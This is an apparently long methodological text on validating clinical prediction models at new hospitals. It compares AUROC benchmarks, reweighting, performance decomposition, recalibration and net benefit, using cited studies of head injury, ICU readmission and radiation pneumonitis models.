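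Comparing AUROCs is more informative here than comparing individual weights. Debray and colleagues refitted the clot model in each external dataset. In the second dataset, the weight for oral contraceptive use changed from 0.76 to −7.02, which would mean that the pill almost eliminates the risk of a clot. Hardly anyone in that dataset took the pill, so the weight had a standard error of 58.62 and would barely change how the model ranks those patients.

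### Fourteen validations of a head injury model

Nieboer and colleagues compared these tools on real data. They used one arm of an international drug trial to build a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its predictors are age, a score for how well the patient can move, and whether the pupils react to light. The model scored 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.74) on the data used to build it. They then tested it on 14 other studies.

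They also ran a permutation test that Wang and Lee had proposed in 2015 as a single check of whether a model transfers to a new site. The test shuffles patients between the development and external datasets, builds a model on the shuffled development set and scores it on the shuffled external set. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores that fall below the score from the unshuffled data. If it is under 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two populations are alike, and the model should be revised before use.

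| Study | Spread of linear predictor, relative to home | Transfer score | Model-based | Refitted | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIUS | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| SLIN | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| SAP | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| PEG | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| HIT I | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| UK4 | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
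| TCDB | 1.56 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SKB | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| EBIC | 1.55 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| HIT II | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| NABIS | 1.30 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| CSTAT | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| PHARMOS | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| APOE | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

HIT I shows the same pattern in real patients as the second hospital in the worked example. The transfer score of 0.72 was almost the same as the home score, but the linear predictor varied 40% more than at home, and a correct model would have scored 0.77. Refitting the three weights raised the AUROC to 0.79. In the terms used for the sepsis model, −0.01 = −0.08 + 0.07. The patients were easier to rank by 0.08, but the imported model's wrong weights removed 0.07 of that gain.

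In SLIN, the score fell to 0.68 because of the patient mix rather than model error. The patients varied 11% less than those in the development data, a correct model would have scored 0.69, and refitting the model brought no improvement.

The permutation test got both of these wrong. It passed HIT I (p = 0.90) and rejected SLIN (p = 0.00 after rounding). The test checks only whether the transfer score is unusually low, so bad weights can pass if the patients are more varied, and good weights can fail if the patients are less varied.

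Ten studies passed the permutation test, but Nieboer and colleagues conclude that only TIUS and PEG deserved to. They consider the model not transportable to the other eight, where they think wrong coefficients had a substantial influence. That seems too harsh for some of the eight. In APOE, the transfer score was 0.85 and refitting did not improve it, so the model ranked those patients as well as these three predictors allow. But it underestimated the size of the predictor effects. Going by the bell-curve formula, the log-odds of death rose about 1.7 times as fast as the model predicted. UK4, TCDB, EBIC and CSTAT are similar but milder cases, with gains of only 0.01 or 0.02 from refitting, which could easily be chance or overfitting.

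The model-based value is what the imported model would score if the predictor effects were as strong as those in the model. The transfer score was higher than this value in six of the 14 studies, so the value is not an upper limit on what the imported model can score, let alone on what a local model could.

### When refitting changes nothing

Studies with the opposite problem, where effects are weaker than the model assumes, are harder to interpret. Nieboer and colleagues simulated this problem with one normally distributed predictor. At the external site, the predictor's standard deviation was 1.5 instead of 1, and its true weight was 2 instead of the model's 3. They generated 1,000 pairs of datasets at each of three sample sizes, from 40 to 200 patients per dataset.

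The median home score and transfer score were both 0.92. The median model-based value was 0.96, so a model with correct predictions for patients this varied would have scored higher. But the refitted score was also 0.92. With one predictor, refitting only rescales the linear predictor, which keeps the patients in the same order unless the predictor's effect changes direction. The AUROC therefore shows no gap between the imported model and a local one.

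The predicted risks are still wrong. For a patient whose predictor is 1 unit above the point where the risk is 50%, the imported model gives a log-odds of 3, or a risk of 95%, when the true log-odds is 2, or 88%. For a patient 1 unit below that point, the model predicts a risk of 5% when the true risk is 12%. A hospital that used a 10% threshold for treatment would leave this second patient untreated.

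The permutation test rejected 1% to 3% of these simulated validations, fewer than the 5% to 6% it rejected when the two sites were identical. It rejected 18% to 39% when the model was correct and the only difference was that the patients varied less. The test became more likely to reject a correct model in this way as the sample size grew.

Under the bell-curve assumptions, a short formula connects the model-based value to calibration:

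Φ⁻¹(transfer score) ≈ calibration slope × Φ⁻¹(model-based c-statistic)

The calibration slope is how much the true log-odds rise, on average, for each rise of 1 in the linear predictor. It is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too cautious. At the second hospital in the worked example, the slope was 0.8 and the model-based value was about 0.81, which corresponds to a standard normal quantile of 0.884. Multiplying that quantile by the slope gives 0.707, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.76, the transfer score. A transfer score below the model-based value therefore largely reflects a low calibration slope.

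The next table shows which problems each benchmark can find. Three of its rows come from the worked example and its variants.

| What changed at the external site | Home | Transfer | Model-based | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients vary less, model right (third hospital) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Patients vary more, weights in the wrong proportions (second hospital) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
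| Patients vary more, effect weaker than predicted (simulation) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Effects much stronger than predicted (APOE) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Weights in the wrong proportions, spread and calibration unchanged (variant with weights 0.35 and 1.2) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The model-based value differs from the transfer score when predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious, whether or not the ranking suffers. The refitted score differs from the transfer score when the weights are in the wrong proportions. In the last row, only refitting detects the problem, because the predicted risks are distributed exactly as in the development setting. Neither benchmark would reveal that every risk is too high by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Detecting this problem, which occurred in the first external clot dataset, requires comparing the average predicted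 risk with the outcome's frequency.

### Model-based values across 158 validations

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) is the largest application so far. It tested 104 published models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 combinations. As mentioned earlier, the median AUROC of these models fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The median model-based AUROC was 0.68, which Van Calster and colleagues cite as an adjusted external score.

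Patient mix therefore accounts for the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, and the models account for the fall from 0.68 to 0.64. These medians suggest that patient mix explains two thirds of the total fall, while Gulati and colleagues put its share at about half. Both estimates are larger than the third suggested earlier. The two-thirds figure is approximate because 47 of the 158 validations had no published score from the model's development data, and a difference between medians need not equal the typical difference.

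Trials usually enroll a narrow range of patients, so we would expect case mix to account for a large share of the fall. That share varied by disease. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the medians were 0.76 in the development data, 0.71 for the model-based value and 0.70 in the trials, so almost all of the fall was due to case mix. For heart failure and for the prevention of heart disease in healthy people, case mix and model error contributed more evenly.

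The models' share is a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain by replacing them. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so the typical model's predictions were much too extreme. By the formula above, a slope of 0.64 would reduce an AUROC of 0.68 to about 0.62, which is more than enough to explain the observed AUROC of 0.64. Some of these models probably had weights in the wrong proportions, and others had weights that were too large but in the right proportions. The model-based value can't distinguish between these two problems.

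### Reweighting the external patients

Instead of predicting what the score should be for the new patients, one can make the new patients resemble the old ones and score the model again. Each external patient with characteristics x gets a weight:

w(x) = frequency of x at the development site / frequency of x at the external site

A validation patient of a kind that is twice as common at the development site gets a weight of 2. With many predictors, there are too many combinations to count, so analysts usually estimate the weights with a model that predicts which dataset a patient came from, without using the outcome. If the two datasets are the same size and the model gives a patient a 75% probability of coming from the development site, the weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. In the AUROC, each pair of one patient with the outcome and one without counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

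Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups with predicted risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, and that these predictions are correct at the development site. The external site has a larger share of its patients in the 30% group.

| | Development site | External site | External site, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group, out of 100 | 40, 20, 40 | 20, 60, 20 | 40, 20, 40 |
| AUROC if the predicted risks are right at the external site | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
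| AUROC if the true risks there are 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

If the predicted risks are correct, weighting fully restores the home score, so patient mix accounts for the whole fall. If the true risks lie closer together than the predicted ones, most of the fall remains after weighting. Even then, the model ranks the three groups correctly, and a local model using the same information would score no higher.

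In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues applied such weights to eight prediction models for blood clots in 12 external datasets. The AUROCs varied less between datasets after weighting, so case mix accounted for part of the variation. In their simulations, the weighted AUROC was unbiased only if the membership model allowed for nonlinear effects. This fits the earlier example, in which a membership model without squared terms could not detect a difference in spread.

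It also required overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the development site must also occur at the external site. Data from a hospital that treats nobody over 80 can't show how the model performs on 85-year-olds, however the patients are weighted. Overlap is more likely between two hospitals of the same type than between a hospital and a general practice. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2026) treats these two settings as separate problems. Testing a model from Manchester's hospitals across all British hospitals concerns its generalizability, and testing it in primary care concerns its transportability.

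When overlap is partial, a few patients with large weights can also dominate the result. In the three-group example, the 100 weighted patients give about as much information as 60 unweighted ones. Less information is lost when a varied group is weighted to resemble a uniform one than the reverse. If predictors follow bell curves, 1,000 patients from the second hospital in the worked example would count as about 870 after weighting, and 1,000 from the third hospital, whose patients vary less than the development hospital's, would count as about 400.

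### Patient similarity at five Dutch hospitals

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that logistic membership models measure similarity badly. Such a model learns what separates two datasets, so it can rate a patient as more typical of the development site the less the patient resembles anyone there. They instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the data from them. After training on development patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how much a patient differs from the development patients. A development site can share the trained network without sharing its patient records.

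They tested this on 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter at one of five Dutch hospitals, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. They developed a logistic regression at four of the hospitals and validated it at the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the external site. They measured performance mainly by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better.

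Performance differed from internal validation at four of the hospitals. After weighting, the difference shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that unusual patients caused most of it. The difference remained larger at Hospital 5, where mortality was 2.7% and weighting raised it only to 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the development hospitals. This suggests that patients with the same characteristics had different outcomes there.

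The evidence for this is weak. About 45 of Hospital 5's 1,672 patients died (2.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.5%), so chance alone could explain the difference. The weights may also have been imperfect. They are ratios of similarity scores based on reconstruction error, which is not a true frequency, so the weighted patients may not match the development patients on every predictor. Hospital 5 differed a lot on some predictors. For example, surgeons there reached the heart through the groin in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Anyone who uses this method should check that the weighted averages of the predictors match those of the development patients.

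A difference in mortality changes the Brier score even when the model is no better or worse at telling patients apart. A model that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.033 where 3.4% of patients die and 0.027 where 2.8% do.

The study also divided each external hospital's patients into those who resembled the development patients and those who did not, setting the cutoff at the dissimilarity that 90% of development patients fall below. Errors were markedly larger among the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. These patients made up a substantial share at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where the researchers recommend adapting the model. Their share was small at Hospitals 2 and 3, where the researchers would flag them and withhold predictions.

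Those recommendations assume that a model adapted to the dissimilar patients would do better on them. It might not, because unusual patients are often sicker, and a group with higher mortality tends to have a higher Brier score under any model. Comparing the imported model with a refitted one within the dissimilar group would test the assumption.

### Moving the home score to the new site

A hospital considering a model can instead weight the development patients to resemble its own and estimate the AUROC it should expect. This requires predictors from the hospital but no outcomes, which is useful for a new service or an outcome that takes years to occur. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, worked out when such estimates are valid, including for misspecified models.

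*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) describes three ways to estimate an AUROC in a target population from data collected elsewhere. The weighting method counts pairs of source patients in proportion to their weights. The outcome-model method fits a separate risk model to the source data, applies it to the target patients, and counts pairs of them in proportion to the predicted risks. Using the imported model's own predictions instead would give the model-based c-statistic. The third method combines the first two and is doubly robust, meaning it gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the risk model is correct.

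All three assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both sites. In the worked example, they can predict the fall in AUROC at the third hospital, but at the second they would predict an AUROC of about 0.81 instead of the actual 0.76. Detecting that error requires outcome data from the second hospital.

### Splitting a fall in performance

Once outcomes are available, a hospital can divide the change in a model's performance into a part due to patient mix and a part due to changed predictor effects. To do this, it estimates how the model would perform on the new patients if their outcomes still followed the development site's pattern. The difference between performance at the development site and this estimate is due to patient mix, and the difference between this estimate and actual performance on the new patients is due to changed predictor effects.

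The split between patient mix and changed effects depends on which site's patients one uses for the comparison. In the three-group example with true risks of 20%, 30% and 40%, the AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.58. With the external site's patients, the intermediate AUROC is 0.65, so patient mix and changed effects each account for about 0.08 of the fall. With the development site's patients, the intermediate AUROC is the reweighted 0.61, so changed effects account for 0.11 and patient mix for 0.04. Both splits are correct. They differ because bringing the risks closer together lowers the AUROC more in a population with many patients at the extremes.

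*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the changed effects on a third population, made up of the kinds of people found at both sites, so it doesn't have to choose between the sites. It attributes the differences in performance between each site's own population and this shared one to patient mix. This also deals with missing overlap, because it doesn't require estimating how the model would perform at a site on people whom that site lacks. The paper's example is an employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where, as at small hospitals, there is enough data to evaluate a model but not to train one.

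Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, also estimate how much each variable contributes to a drop in performance. When they applied a readmission model trained on a hospital's general patients to its patients with heart failure, accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mostly because of the difference in patient mix. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did not help find the cause. Their method identified two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and one to mental illness and substance use in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients had used or were using such substances.

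A second example had the opposite result. The accuracy of a model of public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same characteristics were not equally likely to be covered in the two states. Income was the most important variable, perhaps because the cost of living differs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach to find subgroups with especially large drops in performance, which an average over all patients can hide.

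These methods work with measures that average over individual patients, such as accuracy. The AUROC instead averages over pairs of patients, and Feng and colleagues leave its decomposition to future work.

For diagnostic models, van Amsterdam's definition of case mix includes how common the disease is. When the disease becomes more common, every patient's risk rises, so a decomposition of this kind assigns part of the change to predictor effects. This could mislead a hospital into replacing the model's weights when it only needed to raise all the predicted risks.

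### Improvements these tools can't find

None of these methods establishes whether a better local model exists. Even when a fall in performance is due entirely to the patients, a local model may perform much better than the imported one. In the example with fever and low temperature, a decomposition would attribute the whole fall from 0.66 to 0.30 to the patients, yet a local model scored 0.70. Feng and colleagues note that the usual remedy for such a fall is to retrain on reweighted development data. Retraining makes sense only if the imported model was not the best one for the new patients, even though the relationship between characteristics and risk had not changed.

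An earlier conference abstract by De Jong and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, gives the uncertain benefit of local revision as a reason for standardizing AUROCs. A standardized AUROC can show whether predictor effects have changed, but not how much new weights would help. New weights would not improve the ranking in the three-group example, but they raised the AUROC by 0.07 in HIT I.

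Refitting comes closest to an answer because it produces a local model. But it can miss improvements that need a different model form or new information, such as the extra test at the third hospital in the worked example. A small hospital may only have enough data to refit a model with three predictors, and the gain from doing so is best treated as an estimate of what new weights alone would add.

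## Deciding whether to keep, recalibrate or replace the model

A hospital can keep the model, recalibrate it (correct the predicted risks without reordering the patients), refit it (estimate new weights for the same predictors) or train a new one. The choice depends on the oracle gap, the model's calibration and how many local patients the hospital has.

| What the hospital finds | First choice | Main argument against it |
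|---|---|---|
| Small gap, good calibration | Keep the model | The gap may be small only because the local model was poor |
| Small gap, poor calibration | Recalibrate | One correction for everyone can leave some groups with wrong risks |
| Large gap, ample local data | Refit or retrain locally | The hospital has to maintain the new model |
| Large gap, little local data | Retrain on pooled data | Outside patients can bring in associations that are false locally |
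| Small gap, both scores low | Collect better data | New measurements cost money and may not help |

### How many patients a gap represents

No fixed number separates a small gap from a large one, so it helps to translate the gap into patients. At the second hospital in the worked example, the imported model has an AUROC of 0.76 and the best local model has 0.81. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the hospital flags those with the highest predicted risks, it could set each model's cutoff so that 90% of the 900 patients without the outcome are not flagged. Each model would then cause 90 false alarms.

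Under the bell-curve assumptions, the average scores of patients with and without the outcome are 1 standard deviation apart for the imported model (AUROC 0.76) and 1.25 apart for the local model (AUROC 0.81). The cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for patients without the outcome, so it is 0.28 above the average for patients with the outcome in the imported model and 0.03 above it in the local one. The imported model therefore identifies Φ(−0.28), or 39 of the 100 patients with the outcome, and the local model identifies Φ(−0.03), or 49.

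The imported model could also find 49 patients, but it would raise about 136 false alarms instead of 90. The benefit of a local model is smaller when the AUROC gap is 0.02. A local model with an AUROC of 0.78 would then find about four more patients than the imported one at the same cutoff. A hospital can avoid the bell-curve assumptions by counting these patients directly in its test data.

### Net benefit

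A hospital that acts on predicted risks needs a threshold, such as treating everyone with a risk of at least 20%. At that risk, one patient in five has the outcome, so the threshold implies that the hospital will accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine both kinds of result in one number. For a threshold t and n patients:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

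*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 patients with the outcome in every 100 and treating nobody unnecessarily.

If both models in the example are well calibrated, a cutoff that gives 90 false alarms corresponds to a risk of about 20%. Each false alarm then counts a quarter as much as a true positive. The imported model's net benefit is (39 − 22.5)/1,000, or 0.0165, and the local model's is (49 − 22.5)/1,000, or 0.0265. The difference of 0.010 comes from the local model's ten extra true positives per 1,000 patients.

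To compare two models, a hospital should first agree on a clinically reasonable range of thresholds. At each threshold, it then calculates the net benefit of both models on the same test patients. It also calculates the net benefits of treating everyone and treating no one, because even a model with a high AUROC may not do better than these. In the example, both models are worth using because their net benefits are higher than those of treating everyone (−0.125) and treating no one (0).

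Net benefit also depends on calibration. Suppose the imported model comes from a hospital where 20% of patients have the outcome, so that its odds are 2.25 times too high where only 10% do. With a threshold of exactly 20%, the results per 1,000 patients are:

| Model | AUROC | True positives | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported, unchanged | 0.76 | 69 | 278 | 0.000 |
| Imported, recalibrated | 0.76 | 38 | 85 | 0.016 |
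| Local | 0.81 | 49 | 91 | 0.026 |

Using the unchanged model is no better than treating no one, because it leads to treatment for many patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. Recalibrating it raises net benefit by 0.016, and replacing the recalibrated model with the local one adds another 0.010. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would miss the gain from recalibration, which is larger and takes less work to achieve.

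### Keeping the model

If the gap is small and the existing model is well calibrated, the hospital has little to gain from a new one. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers offering advice and found broad agreement that researchers build too many models from scratch. For example, about 60 models already predict the course of breast cancer, and most use the same predictors.

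Before settling on the imported model, the hospital should check that the local model was trained on enough patients to be a useful benchmark. Otherwise, the small gap between the two models could mean that both perform poorly. The hospital should also check calibration within important groups of patients, since overestimated risks in one group can cancel out underestimated risks in another. Calibration can drift as patients and treatments change, so even if it is good now, the hospital should check it again on later patients.

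### Recalibrating

Recalibration treats the imported model's log-odds as a single predictor and fits a new equation to local outcomes:

corrected log-odds = α + β × imported log-odds

Intercept recalibration fixes β at 1 and estimates only α, so it shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. It suits a model whose predicted risks are consistently too high or too low. Slope recalibration also estimates β, which pulls the predicted risks together or spreads them apart.

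Recalibration doesn't close a gap in AUROC, because it keeps the patients in the same order as long as the slope β is positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* recalibrated two older models for lung inflammation after radiotherapy on its 580 development patients. One of them, QUANTEC, uses only the average radiation dose to the lungs, and its log-odds are −3.87 + 0.126 × dose. Recalibration with an intercept of α = 3.287 and a slope of β = 1.299 changed the log-odds to −1.74 + 0.164 × dose and left the AUROC at 0.666.

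The other, the Appelt model, combines the lung dose with six weights for clinical features such as smoking and age. Recalibrating it by multiplying all its weights by 0.616 left its AUROC at 0.628. When the researchers removed the clinical features, the AUROC rose to 0.666. The clinical weights had been making the ranking of patients worse, and recalibration could not correct this because scaling all the weights equally does not change the ranking.

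#### A steady AUROC with risks that are too high

The same study also built a new model, whose AUROC was 0.708 where it was developed and 0.718 at an outside hospital. But its calibration-in-the-large there (the α that intercept recalibration would estimate) was −1.043. The predicted odds were therefore about 2.8 times too high, and a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%.

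Although only 25 of the 100 outside patients had lung inflammation, the evidence that the model overestimates risk is much clearer than the evidence about its AUROC. By a standard approximation, α is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value of −1.043.

The study also reports net benefit at the outside hospital, where flagged patients might get stricter limits on lung dose or closer follow-up. The figures for treating everyone follow from the 25% outcome rate.

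| Risk threshold | Model | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 15% | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| 25% | 0.023 | 0.000 |

At the two lower thresholds, using the model was hardly better than giving every patient the extra precautions. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a well-calibrated model with the same AUROC would have a net benefit of about 0.08 at the 25% threshold, more than three times the reported figure.

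The researchers suggest that correcting the intercept may be enough, because the calibration slope was 1.133, close to 1. They attribute the overestimate to lung inflammation being less common at the outside hospital (25%, compared with 31% at the home hospital). That difference is only 0.28 on the log-odds scale, so it explains about a quarter of the error.

The rest of the error may already have been present in the development population. The recalibrated QUANTEC equation gives a patient with the average lung dose of 9.9 gray a risk of 47%, although only 31% of the development patients had the outcome. Training software can produce this kind of error if it gives patients with the outcome the same total weight as patients without it. That would raise the log-odds by 0.81, and adding the 0.28 gives about 1.1, which is close to the observed error.

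The new model's Brier score also suggests that equal weighting caused the overestimate. The score was 0.215 on the model's own development patients, slightly worse than the 0.213 from giving everyone the average risk, even though the study reports perfect calibration in those patients. If equal weighting is the cause, the outside hospital should still recalibrate the model, but the overestimate is weak evidence of how its patients differ from the development patients.

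Whether recalibration is enough also depends on the oracle gap, which nobody has measured at that hospital. With 25 cases, a local model with nine predictors would be too unreliable to use as a benchmark.

#### Objections to recalibrating

Poor calibration does not always make a model harmful. Van Calster and colleagues used data from 894 women to test ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The tumors were malignant 23% more often than ADNEX predicted. At a risk threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery. Recalibrating ADNEX would be sensible but less urgent than recalibrating the model in the lung study.

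A recalibrated model also looks perfectly calibrated on the patients used to correct it, even if it still has faults. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the fitting removes exactly the errors that a calibration test on the same data would detect. The hospital needs data from later patients to find out whether the correction works.

### Replacing the model with ample local data

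If the gap is large and the hospital has thousands of patients, it makes sense to estimate new weights. Binuya and colleagues describe a procedure that compares the original model with versions that have a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full set of new weights, and selects the simplest one that fits adequately. If new weights are not enough, the hospital can add predictors or try a more flexible type of model.

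The commercial tool Pacmed Critical shows how much retraining can achieve. It predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within seven days, which helps doctors decide when a discharge is safe. Its developers trained it on 15,753 admissions at Amsterdam University Medical Center, where its AUROC was 0.78.

de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested the tool at Leiden University Medical Center. The two hospitals seemed well matched. Both are Dutch academic centers, and their patients were similar in age, sex and body mass index. On Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019, the tool scored 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.76).

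The same type of model, trained on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015, scored 0.79 on the patients from 2018 and 2019, so the gap was 0.07. Adding the patients from 2016 and 2017 to the training data left the score at 0.79, so more patients of the same kind would probably not have raised it much.

Using the same split as before, we can divide the 0.06 fall in discrimination from Amsterdam to Leiden into −0.01 from case mix and 0.07 from the model. Leiden's patients were no harder to rank than Amsterdam's, so the whole fall came from the model.

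The original tool was poorly calibrated in Leiden, so the researchers recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve that never reverses the order of two patients. This brought its calibration slope to 1.0 and its intercept to −0.09, but its AUROC was still only 0.72. The net benefits below compare this recalibrated tool with the final retrained model, so they mainly reflect the difference in how well the two models rank patients.

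| Risk threshold | Original tool, recalibrated | Retrained in Leiden |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.03 | 0.035 |
| 10% | about 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 20% | about 0.002 | 0.005 |

At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the benefit of retraining was equivalent to about 5 more true positives per 1,000 discharges. Leiden had about 1,100 eligible discharges a year, so this is equivalent to identifying five or six more patients a year who would return to intensive care or die, without keeping any other patients there longer.

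The new weights may not account for all of the 0.07 improvement, because Leiden also added features, including the patient's specialty and several measures of how ill the patient was. Specialty alone is quite informative, since 4.3% of surgical patients returned or died, compared with 11% of all others. A second local model without the added features would have shown how much of the improvement came from the new weights.

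### Replacing the model with little local data

A hospital with a large performance gap and few patients cannot rely on a model trained on those patients alone. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, the 2025 study of a multi-hospital version of Pacmed Critical, tested whether data from other hospitals can make up for the shortage of local patients. It used records from Amsterdam University Medical Center and two large teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam.

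The researchers trained one model on combined data from OLVG and Maasstad and tested it at the university hospital. It scored 0.711, compared with 0.705 for a model trained on OLVG alone, 0.697 for one trained on Maasstad alone and 0.765 for the university hospital's own model. Pooling the two hospitals' data therefore barely reduced the gap with the university hospital's own model. The results look very different when patients who had heart surgery are separated from the rest.

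| University hospital patients | Pooled model | Local model | Gap | Average predicted risk (pooled) | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.014 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Others | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.016 | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| All | 0.711 | 0.765 | 0.054 | 8.1% | 5.9% |

(The gaps are averages over five test rounds, so one differs by 0.001 from the rounded scores.)

Within each patient group, the pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local one. Most of the overall gap between the models arose because the pooled model ranked the risk of heart surgery patients too high relative to everyone else's. A strict local protocol governs these patients' admission and discharge, which may explain why so few return. The local model relied most on whether a patient had had a blood test for heart muscle damage, probably because having the test identifies heart surgery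 patients.

A single correction for all patients would lower every predicted risk but leave this error in place. A separate intercept for heart surgery patients would reduce their predicted log-odds by about 1.2 and rank them below many of the other patients. By a rough calculation from the table, the pooled model's AUROC would then rise to about 0.76, nearly the same as the local model's.

Recalibration can close a gap in AUROC if it adjusts predictions differently for different groups of patients, and it requires far fewer patients than retraining. But it still takes about 1,400 heart surgery patients to observe 30 who return or die.

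In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,592 combinations of sample sizes and differences between a local and an outside population. Models trained on both local and outside patients generally performed better than models trained on local patients alone. Adjusting only the intercept worked poorly when predictor effects differed between the populations, and adjusting the slope as well made calibration less stable.

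In the simulation, the most consistent method was to train the model on all patients, local and outside, and give outside patients more weight the more they resembled the local ones. This makes it a good default for a hospital that doesn't know how its patients differ from those elsewhere. The simulation used only logistic regression with up to 14 measured predictors, so the result may not apply to more flexible models.

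With very few local outcomes, even updating a model can make its predictions worse. *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) adapted a survival model from one group of breast cancer patients to another. In samples of 100 local patients, with a median of 11 deaths within three years, the original model predicted three-year survival better than the updated one. A hospital with so few outcomes may do best to keep the original model for now, treat its predicted risks with caution and collect more outcomes.

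### When both models do poorly

The OLVG model scored 0.740 at OLVG and 0.705 at Maasstad, a drop of 0.035. The local model scored 0.709 at Maasstad, so the oracle gap accounted for only 0.004 of the drop, and retraining would barely improve the score.

Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so it lacks a large group of low-risk patients who are easy to tell apart from the rest. At the other two hospitals, local models scored 0.695 and 0.681 on patients who had not had heart surgery. The available features seem to separate such patients only moderately well at all three hospitals.

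Better predictors offer the best chance of improvement in this situation. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* draws a similar distinction for calibration. If patients with the same predicted risk have different true risks, correcting the predictions cannot help, and the model needs retraining or new information. For discharge from intensive care, that information might be more detailed measures of illness or facts about the receiving ward.

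Before paying for new measurements, a hospital should try a more flexible local model, because two models of the same type can miss the same patterns. It should also calculate the net benefit. At Maasstad, 7.1% of patients return or die. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.709 has a net benefit of about 0.013 at a threshold of 10%, equivalent to correctly flagging 13 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. That may well justify using a mediocre model while the hospital looks for a better one.

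### What a local model costs

A local model needs staff who can extract the data, match the features and check the results. The Leiden and Amsterdam hospitals used different record systems, so the researchers had to map one hospital's features onto the other's before they could begin testing. De Hond and colleagues warn that highly tailored models may take too much work to spread widely. Pacmed sells locally trained versions, and its employees took part in both the Leiden study and the 2025 study, so independent estimates of the costs and gains would be useful.

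Keeping a model up to date takes further work. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared updates over six years at intervals ranging from three months (24 updates) to two years (three updates). Each update required estimating one parameter for a new intercept, two for a new intercept and slope, or 15 for a complete refit. A procedure that tested whether the model needed a change made fewer updates than any fixed schedule.

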